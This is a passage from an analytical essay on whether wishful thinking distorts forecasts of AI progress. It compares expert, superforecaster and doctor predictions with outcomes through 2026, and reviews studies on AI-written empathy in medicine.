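Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this result came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column they took for a list of experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AGI researchers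 put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's dates were more than 75 years away. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the people trying to build AGI seem to have expected it sooner than outsiders. Wishful bias is again only one possible explanation.

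A more direct test of wishful bias is whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named this supposed tendency the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier analysis, *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37 (16%). If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall that close by chance.

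The test is evidence against the idea that people predict AI will arrive in the last few years of their lives, but someone who hopes to see AI could also predict an earlier date. A 30-year-old can say "in 20 years" and expect to live for decades after that. A more informative test would check whether older people, who have less time left, expect AI sooner than younger people do. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong found at most a very weak tendency for 50-year-olds to predict that AI would arrive just within their lifetimes. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also concludes that the Maes-Garreau law probably has little effect on forecasts.

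The predictions did cluster, with about 36% putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen older predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work seem important but is too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. This concern for reputation could lead even someone who doesn't want AI to predict an early date. All 15 expired predictions were too early, but a prediction can't prove too late until someone builds human-level AI.

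### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

Narrower milestones provide a better record because some of them have happened. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 of these, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their median dates with events up to mid-2023, and counts six dates that were too early and six that were too late. The dates in the article's table instead suggest that six milestones arrived early and seven or eight arrived late or were overdue, depending on whether a delay of half a year counts. Either way, the errors were fairly balanced.

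| Milestone | 2016 survey's date | 2022 survey's date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

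Despite this balance, the forecasts erred differently for near and distant dates. The researchers surveyed in 2016 dated nine milestones to 2022 or earlier, and only the poker milestone arrived on time. The six milestones that came early all had a median date of 2026. This could mean that researchers were too hopeful about the near future and too cautious about the years after it, but the timing of the count also matters, because in mid-2023 a milestone dated 2026 could count as early but not yet as late.

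A fairer check on those milestones is possible at the end of 2026. Fifteen had a median date of 2026, so if the forecasters were calibrated, seven or eight should have arrived by then. Six had arrived by mid-2023, so only one or two of the other nine were needed to match the forecasts. Those nine included reading a passage aloud indistinguishably from a person and composing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. AI has probably achieved enough of them to show that the 2026 dates were too late on the whole, although judges would have to settle each case.

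Mathematics provides the clearest update to the tally. Todd (2026) recounts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals until 2066. They had expected it to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and a system that solves important open problems can presumably do that too. These two milestones bring the number of early arrivals to at least eight. Both came decades early, whereas the milestones that were overdue in mid-2023 can be at most about six years late so far.

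AI Impacts asked mostly different researchers about the same milestones in 2022, and their dates were much less accurate. By mid-2023, nine milestones had been reached, all before the median date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some had been reached before the survey began. For instance, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

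A wish for fast progress would not produce such errors. A machine had won the poker game three years earlier, and the simplest explanation is that most respondents hadn't heard about it. A dislike of AI might also lead someone to predict too late a date for an unwelcome milestone, but that explanation is less simple here.

Habit may also play a part. Alexander describes a joke called Platt's law, that powerful AI is always about 30 years away, and suggests that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable. If the researchers had given the same distances in both surveys, their dates would have moved six years later. The median move was three years, halfway between that and no change. Someone who always thinks of a moderately hard task as "about six years away" will predict too early a date when progress is slow and too late a date when it is fast, whatever she hopes will happen.

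### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both given low probabilities to the progress that AI made on four tests.

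| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

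For the Olympiad, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The logarithmic penalties, 2.45 and 3.77, show more clearly that the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Events with a probability of 8.6% happen about once in 12 times, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, even though the same improvements in language models probably caused several of them.

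On climate technology, the participants made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

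These errors look like wishful bias, but the participants could have made them without any wishes. People who worry about threats to humanity would presumably welcome clean technology and might well dread powerful AI, and they expected too much progress in clean technology and too little in AI. They could also have just failed to foresee that AI would speed up and that clean technology would develop slowly. The tournament's results don't include ratings of how much each person wanted each outcome, so they can't separate the two explanations.

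The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. If an analyst in 2022 had assumed that experts are too enthusiastic about their own subjects and adjusted all their forecasts toward slower progress, the climate forecasts would have improved and the AI forecasts would have become worse. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

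The tournament also provides a weak test of whether fear distorts forecasts. Participants who saw a high risk of catastrophe by 2100 were about as accurate on the short-term questions as those who saw a low risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. If fear had seriously impaired judgment, the most worried should have done worse. The test is weak because a person can think a catastrophe likely without being especially frightened by it, and because many of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI.

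### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have worked well to assume that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

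| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person three hours, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
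| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | AI researchers | Apparently done in September 2026 |

Todd made the first two forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and they were higher than most. The panel's median forecast was 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The date of 2054 comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. AI seems to have beaten that date by almost 28 years, less than two years after the survey.

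Some experts forecast AI's progress in mathematics much better than others. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey by the panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. If the September solution holds, the Brier scores for those two forecasts are 0.04 and 0.49. Todd had given a similar event a 7% chance by December 2027, which would score 0.86. A panel's average error can therefore be large even when some members were nearly right. It would be useful to know which outcome those members wanted.

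Todd's article is one person's selection of forecasts, and the groups did not all answer the same questions. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by late 2026, so not every forecast was too cautious.

Company leaders' optimism should be judged with particular care because they choose what to predict in public. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, gold at the Olympiad, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, a site that selects loud predictions will mostly include bold ones, which fail more often. Leaders' early dates are consistent with a wish for fast progress, but they could also be plans or messages to investors.

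Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey asked 421 people, most with some experience in AI, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the answers. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too high on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

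These forecasters were generally afraid of AI. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030, although they should have expected them to be far away if fear usually led to denial. The forecasters who expected them by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

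Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Denial might explain why the lowest probability went to what was arguably the most frightening development, but many forecasters said they doubted AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on the cybersecurity test. Such reasons can be wrong without being wishful, although wishful thinking can make a weak reason seem convincing.

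Another question that has been resolved, or nearly so, is when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on the same forecasting questions. In a February 2026 survey discussed by Good Judgment, superforecasters gave a median date of 2028, experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had probably drawn level, which falls short of beating them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes part of the evidence. Some questions give forecasters the price from a prediction market, and Dominus found that no forecaster had clearly beaten that price, so a system could score well by copying it. Still, superforecasters gave the earliest date even though they had the most to lose from being overtaken, which is the opposite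 of what denial would produce.

### Why late dates are hard to interpret

Forecasts that turn out too late are evidence against the idea that experts give early dates mainly because they want fast progress. But that wish could still have affected the forecasts, with its effect hidden by a larger error in the other direction. Suppose a researcher underestimates the pace of AI and, without any hopes, would forecast a milestone for 2040. Her hopes move the forecast to 2036, and the milestone arrives in 2030. Her forecast is six years late despite four years of wishful bias, and correcting only for that bias would make it ten years late.

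*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That wish could itself lead researchers to forecast later dates. But people often want AI to slow down because they expect it to advance quickly, as the AI Digest forecasters did, so a preference for slow progress may instead go with earlier dates.

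The order of the groups in Todd's comparison only partly fits wishful bias. Company leaders, who presumably want fast progress, gave the earliest dates, and the public, which tends to dislike AI, gave some of the latest. But leaders also know more, because they see their companies' unreleased models. Superforecasters don't fit the pattern, since they underestimated progress as badly as anyone, although in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel they were more hopeful than the experts or the public about AI's effect on the United States.

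Todd's account gives more direct evidence that people misjudged the trend. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, but it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly test scores can rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to add just two points will guess far too low. After Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, the forecasts became more accurate.

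News can also change forecasts quickly without any obvious change in what people want. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score had already passed, a year early, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but their hopes are unlikely to have differed enough to explain the jump. Fresh evidence therefore contributed a lot to the median of 40%, which was almost exactly right.

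To separate wishes from misjudged trends, a panel would have to record how much each member wants each milestone at the time of the forecast, then wait for the outcomes of many milestones. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2030, and members who wanted it had forecast 2034 on average, while those who did not want it had forecast 2038. Both groups faced the same unexpected speed-up, which can explain why both forecasts were too late but not, by itself, why their averages differed by four years. That gap could come from their wishes, or the members who wanted the milestone might have been better informed.

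Comparing the two groups' forecasts for milestones that the first group did not want would help to decide between these explanations. If the first group was better informed, it should be more accurate on those milestones too, but if it was wishful, it should give later dates than the other group. The milestones would have to come from different areas, such as mathematics, robotics and medicine, so that the results do not all depend on one new model.

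An experiment could test the effect of knowledge more quickly. Researchers could ask panelists what they want, then show a random half of them an up-to-date chart of AI's progress. If the late dates came from ignorance of the trend, that half should give earlier and more accurate dates, whatever they want. AI Impacts' 2023 survey allows a cheaper partial check because its public data include both respondents' preferred pace of progress and their dates for specific milestones. An analyst could compare the errors of respondents who preferred slower progress with those of respondents who preferred faster progress, using milestones that AI has since reached and milestones that are now overdue.

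## Clinicians' forecasts of empathic machines

Like AI researchers forecasting the automation of AI research, doctors forecasting empathic machines know the work well and may not want to lose it. Since 2018, several teams have asked doctors and medical students for such forecasts. Nobody can check these forecasts for accuracy yet, but most are so doubtful that the reasons are worth examining.

### British family doctors in 2018

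In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, Blease, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed British general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, for *Computerization and the future of primary care* (2018). They invited 1,474 through an online network that most British GPs belong to, and 720 replied.

The questionnaire began with a statement that some people believe machines will one day replace physicians, while others deny that technology will ever be able to. For each of six tasks, GPs then rated how likely it was that future technology would be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" human doctors, working at least as well as the average GP. They could answer "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "extremely likely", but there was no "don't know" option. Only GPs who answered "likely" or "extremely likely" then estimated how soon technology would be able to do the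 task, choosing one of five periods from 0–4 years to more than 50.

| Task | GPs who thought it likely | Of those, expected it within ten years | Share of all 720 GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Prognosis | 53% | 49% | 26% |
| Treatment plans | 39% | 57% | 22% |
| Referral to other specialists | 38% | 58% | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 32% | 35% | 11% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 27.5% | 1.5% |

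Asked whether technology would be able to replace them in giving empathic care, 69% of the GPs said "extremely unlikely" and another 25% said "unlikely". No more than 24% chose "extremely unlikely" for any other task. Only 40 GPs thought that technology would be able to replace them in giving empathic care, and 11 of those expected it within ten years, by 2028.

The survey did not offer "never" as an option, though Blease and colleagues sometimes report these answers as a belief that technology would "never" provide empathic care as well as the average GP. A GP who saw a 30% chance of such technology would have had to tick "unlikely", as 183 GPs did. The 94% therefore includes people who may have thought an empathic machine quite possible.

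### Dates from believers only

The second question gives misleading dates because the doubters never answered it. Among the 40 GPs who did, the median date for empathic care is 11 to 25 years after the survey, between 2029 and 2043. The median date for diagnosis is in the same period. A health ministry that saw only these medians would conclude that GPs expected both at about the same time, although almost six times as many GPs thought diagnostic technology was likely to come at all.

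One way to include the doubters is to count each of them as answering "never". The fewer believers a milestone has, the more this changes its median. The median for documentation stays at 5 to 10 years, because most GPs were believers. For prognosis, the believers' median is about 11 years away, but the median for all 720 GPs is between 26 and 50 years away. Diagnosis and empathic care no longer have a median date, because fewer than half the GPs expected either.

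Counting every doubter as "never" overcorrects. If "extremely unlikely" meant a 5% chance, "unlikely" 25%, "likely" 75% and "extremely likely" 95%, the GPs' average probability for empathic machines would be 14%, and about 70% of that would come from GPs who were not asked for a date. Those GPs would probably have given late dates. For documentation, prognosis and referral, GPs who answered "extremely likely" gave earlier dates than those who answered "likely", so people who doubt that something will happen presumably expect it even later if it does.

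The median date given by doctors who expect empathic machines can also move later when more doctors come to expect them. If two of ten doctors expect such machines, one in 2030 and the other in 2034, their median is 2032. If a good trial then persuades three more, who each say 2045, the median becomes 2045. This looks like growing pessimism, even though three doctors have become less doubtful and none has become more so. Asking all ten for the probability that empathic machines will exist by 2030, 2040 and 2050 would show the change correctly.

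### Psychiatrists, students and Saudi doctors

Other researchers have reused the question with small changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry* (Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner, 2019) put it to 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries. *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) asked 252 final-year medical students in Ireland about the work of GPs. The students answered in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Most recently, *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* (Alsalman, 2026) surveyed 100 family doctors and psychiatrists in Saudi Arabia at the end of 2025.

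| Who thought replacement likely | Answer options | Empathic care | Diagnosis | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British GPs, 2018 | 4 | 6% | 32% | 80% |
| Psychiatrists, 2019 | 6 | 17% | 54% | 75% |
| Irish students, 2019–20 | 4 | 6% | 37% | 86% |
| Saudi doctors, 2025 | 6 | 24% | 58% | 79% |

Among the psychiatrists, 17% thought empathic machines were likely, almost three times the share of GPs, but much of that difference may come from the answer options. The psychiatrists' scale added "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and about half of the 17% chose "somewhat likely". Only 8% of the psychiatrists gave one of the two firmer answers, compared with 6% of the GPs.

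The psychiatrists' forecasts show the problem with asking only believers for dates even more clearly. The believers' median forecast is 5 to 10 years away for all ten tasks in the survey, including both documentation, which three-quarters of psychiatrists thought technology could take over, and empathic care, which 83% thought it could not. Of those who dated empathic care, 64% expected it within ten years. The width of the published confidence intervals implies that only about 63 people dated it, roughly the number who had answered "likely" or "extremely likely", so the 64% is about 40 psychiatrists, or 5% of the sample.

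Irish students who expected empathic machines gave a median forecast of 26 to 50 years, compared with under ten years among psychiatrists who expected them. The results include 18 student forecasts, but only 16 students had called the technology likely, so at least two forecasts came from students who had not. Three of the 18 were for within ten years. Large majorities of both students and psychiatrists doubted that the technology would arrive at all. These medians are not a sound basis for deciding how many doctors to train.

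The Saudi survey used the same ten tasks and six options as the psychiatrists' survey, so it is the best available check on whether doctors changed their minds after ChatGPT. It found that 24% expected empathic machines, up from 17% of the psychiatrists in 2019. But with 100 respondents that difference could easily be chance, and two-thirds of them were family doctors rather than psychiatrists. Expectations were lower than in 2019 for detecting suicidal thoughts, which only 8% thought AI could take over, compared with 48% of the psychiatrists.

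### Doctors who have used language models

In the Saudi sample, 69 doctors already used AI tools to answer clinical questions or support decisions. They rated replacement as more likely than non-users did, by about half a point on the six-point scale, and the gap remained after Alsalman controlled for age, sex, specialty and experience. But the gap is an average over all ten tasks, so it could come mostly from record-keeping.

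In a larger British survey, Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025) asked about empathy separately, although their question was different. For *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, they asked 1,006 GPs in February 2024 whether ChatGPT and two similar chatbots would improve various parts of care. Empathy was the only task on which more GPs disagreed than agreed, with 65% disagreeing. Among the 205 GPs who had used such tools in their clinical work, 29% agreed that the tools would improve the delivery of empathy, compared with 9% of those who had not.

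That gap might exist because using a chatbot persuades doctors, or because doctors who already liked the idea were the first to try one. Users were more positive about every task, including documentation (78% against 54%), which suggests general enthusiasm rather than something they learned about empathy by using the tools. Asking the same doctors before and after they started using the tools would help settle this. In any case, most users did not agree. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* quotes one GP who had used the tools as saying that they could not replace a clinician's "genuine interest, empathy and intuition".

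Doctors seem less doubtful when asked whether AI could help them, a much easier milestone than replacing them. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, Faria, Goturi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 physicians at a children's hospital in Boston, 65% of whom had used generative AI. Asked whether it would be a useful tool to support empathetic care, 31% agreed, 34% disagreed and 35% were neutral. The neutral answers matter because people with no opinion had to pick a side in the earlier surveys. Only 13% of the doctors contacted gave usable answers, so those interested in AI may be over-represented.

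### Informaticians on American primary care

If doctors doubt empathic machines mainly because such machines threaten their own work, people who build or study medical software should be less doubtful. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2020), in *US primary care in 2029*, ran a Delphi panel of health informaticians, who study how computers can handle medical information. Sixteen answered open questions in the first round, and 13 of them rated the resulting statements in two more. The organisers repeatedly told them to predict what they believed would happen, not what they wanted to happen.

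The informaticians were doubtful as well. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), they rated the likelihood that AI would offer direct resources for delivering empathic care by 2029 at 3.3 on average, and they did not reach consensus. They did agree that empathic care would increase slightly as AI tools became available, possibly because they expected the tools to give doctors more information about patients' lives and to help with shared decisions.

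Panellists with medical degrees were not noticeably more protective of the doctor's role than those without, though there were only six people in each group. Blease and colleagues report that panellists without a medical degree reached consensus that primary care doctors would always be needed for empathy, while those with one did not. But the two groups' average ratings were close, at 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7. On AI delivering empathic care directly, the averages were 3.0 without a medical degree and 3.3 with one.

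The informaticians were asked about only the next ten years, whereas the GPs were asked about any future technology, so the informaticians could have doubted the date without doubting the capability. Brauner and colleagues also gave their AI experts a ten-year horizon. Those experts rated AI with empathy slightly more likely than not, but the question they answered also covered AI that only recognises emotions.

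### Why doctors doubt it

The doubters may have judged the technology of the time correctly. In the journal version of *Artificial intelligence and the future of psychiatry*, Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner cite a review that questioned whether anyone can infer emotions reliably from facial movements. They also describe a neural network that recognised craving and sexual desire in images but was less accurate with confusion and surprise. A doctor who knew of such results had good reason to think an empathic machine was a long way off.

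But this argument supports a late date better than it supports "extremely unlikely", because the question was about future technology and set no deadline. Many respondents also knew little about the technology, and four in ten of the Irish students had never heard the term "machine learning". Progress since then has weakened the argument further. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that people judging written replies have generally found those from AI at least as empathic as those from physicians.

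Doctors' written comments suggest that many of them defined empathy in a way that excludes machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the psychiatrists' comments assumed empathy to be necessarily human. One psychiatrist wrote, "A robot is incapable of being empathetic in a caring relationship." GPs made the same assumption in 2018. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, a review of interview studies in primary care, also found participants who held that only humans can truly show empathy.

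For a doctor who thinks this way, "extremely unlikely" follows from the meaning of "empathy", and no improvement in software would change her answer. That would explain why GPs chose it so much more often for empathy than for anything else, and why even users of chatbots remain doubtful. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some psychiatrists gave reasons that a test could prove wrong, namely that AI would misread posture, eye contact or the subtext of a conversation. Others predicted that patients would always want a human, which is a forecast about demand rather than what a machine can do.

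A doctor who dislikes the idea of a machine comforting her patients may also prefer a definition of empathy that rules it out. Researchers could test how much the definition matters by giving half of a sample of doctors the usual wording and the other half a definition based on patients' ratings in a blinded trial. If doctors given the ratings-based definition were much less doubtful, most of the doubt among the 94% would have been about the meaning of the word.

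The main argument that self-interest shaped GPs' forecasts is that they expected technology to take over their paperwork but not the empathy, which is roughly how many of them would like to divide the work. One GP who wanted to get back to "proper diagnosing and doctoring" wrote, "Please hurry up with the technological advances." In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*, Blease, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2019), who collected the comments, thought this contrast raised questions about whether the forecasts were even-handed. However, paperwork is also the easier task for a machine. Kharko and colleagues describe software that already listens to consultations and turns them into clinical notes.

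The Irish students who planned to become GPs or internists expected AI to change GPs' work less than students planning other specialties did. Blease and colleagues suggest that students may interpret the evidence in ways that protect their own careers. But among the six tasks, they report this difference only for referrals, not for empathic care. The difference could also arise because students who expect AI to transform general practice avoid going into it.

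The 2018 survey contains some evidence that self-interest did not shape the forecasts. GPs' answers were not associated with burnout, job satisfaction or part-time work. About 38% of the GPs reported burnout, and the same share were dissatisfied with their careers. If wishes drove the forecasts, these GPs should have been more likely to say that a machine could do the job. The result counts against a strong effect of wanting to keep the job, but it is a weak test of wishful thinking about empathy, because an exhausted GP may want less paperwork and still want to care for patients. With 94% of GPs on the same side of the question, a modest association would also have been hard to detect.

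Ecken and colleagues' check for wishful bias cannot be run on these forecasts, because none of the surveys reports asking respondents whether they wanted machines to be capable of empathic care. When asked whether AI's benefits in mental health care would outweigh its risks, 36% of the psychiatrists and 64% of the Saudi doctors thought they would. But a psychiatrist could welcome AI for record-keeping and still dislike the idea of it consoling a patient. The informaticians were told to set their wishes aside, but nobody recorded what those wishes were.

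## Experiments on AI-written empathy and what they settle

Many of the doctors who called empathic machines "extremely unlikely" seem to have meant that only a person can have empathy, whatever a machine writes. Psychologists also disagree about what empathy means. Mark Davis complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that everybody defines it differently.

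Three meanings of empathy matter for the health ministry's question: recognising what a patient feels, responding so that the patient feels understood, and sharing the feeling or caring about it. A good doctor often does all three at once, so there is no need to distinguish them. AI may do one without the others, so each meaning needs its own resolution criterion and its own forecast of when AI will meet it.

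| Meaning of empathy | Possible resolution criterion | Date AI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a feeling | AI outscores people on five written tests of emotional understanding | By January 2025 |
| Making someone feel understood | Clinicians who don't know the author rate AI's written replies as more empathic than doctors' | 2023 |
| Sharing a feeling or caring about it | The machine feels something for the patient | No agreed test |

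Whether a forecast turned out wrong can depend on the criterion used to judge it. In 2019 the Topol Review, which the British government commissioned to plan for new technology in the health service, described empathy and compassion as human skills "that AI cannot replicate". That forecast failed within about four years if empathy means making someone feel understood in writing, but nobody has shown it to be wrong if empathy means sharing that person's feelings.

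### Recognising what someone feels

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six language models in December 2024 and January 2025. In one question, a man's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker chooses whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about how best to calm oneself or help an upset colleague. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when researchers first validated them.

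Those people were mostly students, university staff and online workers, so the result doesn't show that AI understands patients better than doctors do. The questions for several of the tests were also available online, so the models might have seen them in training. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain the result, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and the 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult.

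Judging the emotions of a patient who says she is fine while close to tears is harder than judging emotions from a written description. Schlegel and colleagues left out a test of reading emotions from faces and voices, though they cite research in which software matched people at recognising emotions from video and sound.

### Comparing replies without knowing the author

In the best-known comparison of AI with doctors, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' medical questions and put them to ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathic (at least 4 out of 5), compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in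 78.6% of evaluations.

Other teams soon ran similar comparisons. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 of them from 2023 and 2024. AI was rated more empathetic in 13, and dermatologists were rated higher in the other two. Across the 13 studies with usable data, ChatGPT's empathy ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. At that difference, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would have about a 73% chance of being rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen reply from a health professional.

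The lead varied widely between studies. ChatGPT was 2.08 standard deviations ahead of hospital staff who answered complaints, but only 0.15 ahead of neurologists. The neurology study was the only one to use a validated questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, which has ten items, such as whether the doctor let the patient tell her story. Most of the others asked for a single rating. But the neurology study used only four patient emails, which is too few to conclude that better measurement makes the lead disappear.

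The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students, members of the public, or patients, and all of them judged written replies to questions someone else had asked. The professionals were replying to their own patients in only two of the studies. A doctor answering a stranger on Reddit in her spare time is a poor proxy for the doctor in the ministry's question, who knows her patient and can see his face.

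More recent experiments have compared AI with other human writers. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested ChatGPT against five trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line. The 247 raters gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and gave the volunteers' replies 3.47. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written test may not have shown them at their best. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people who read replies about verbal harassment felt about 0.8 standard deviations more heard by AI than by human experts. The experts did no better than untrained people.

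AI's writing isn't always rated more empathetic than doctors'. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals judged explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 43% of doctors' explanations and 42% of AI's earned at least 4 out of 5 for empathy. When doctors revised AI's drafts, the figure was 85%. A ministry that asks only when AI will match doctors might overlook that doctors and AI can do better together than either does alone.

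AI's advantage may come partly from writing longer replies. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people rated two chatbots 4.1 out of 5 for compassion and health professionals 2.6, but longer replies generally scored higher. In one of the studies that Howcroft et al. reviewed, ChatGPT's full-length replies beat those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not clearly beat them.

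AI also seems to have learned a formula for empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing people's words and telling them their feelings make sense, and found that language models consistently use a popular combination of them. The psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. A model trained on many people's writing produces something like their average, and the average of many guesses is often better than most individual guesses.

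A formula that pleases a stranger once might annoy a patient who hears it every week. There is little evidence on this. APS Observer's *Teaching* column reports that many of the 23 studies in the 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy* were short.

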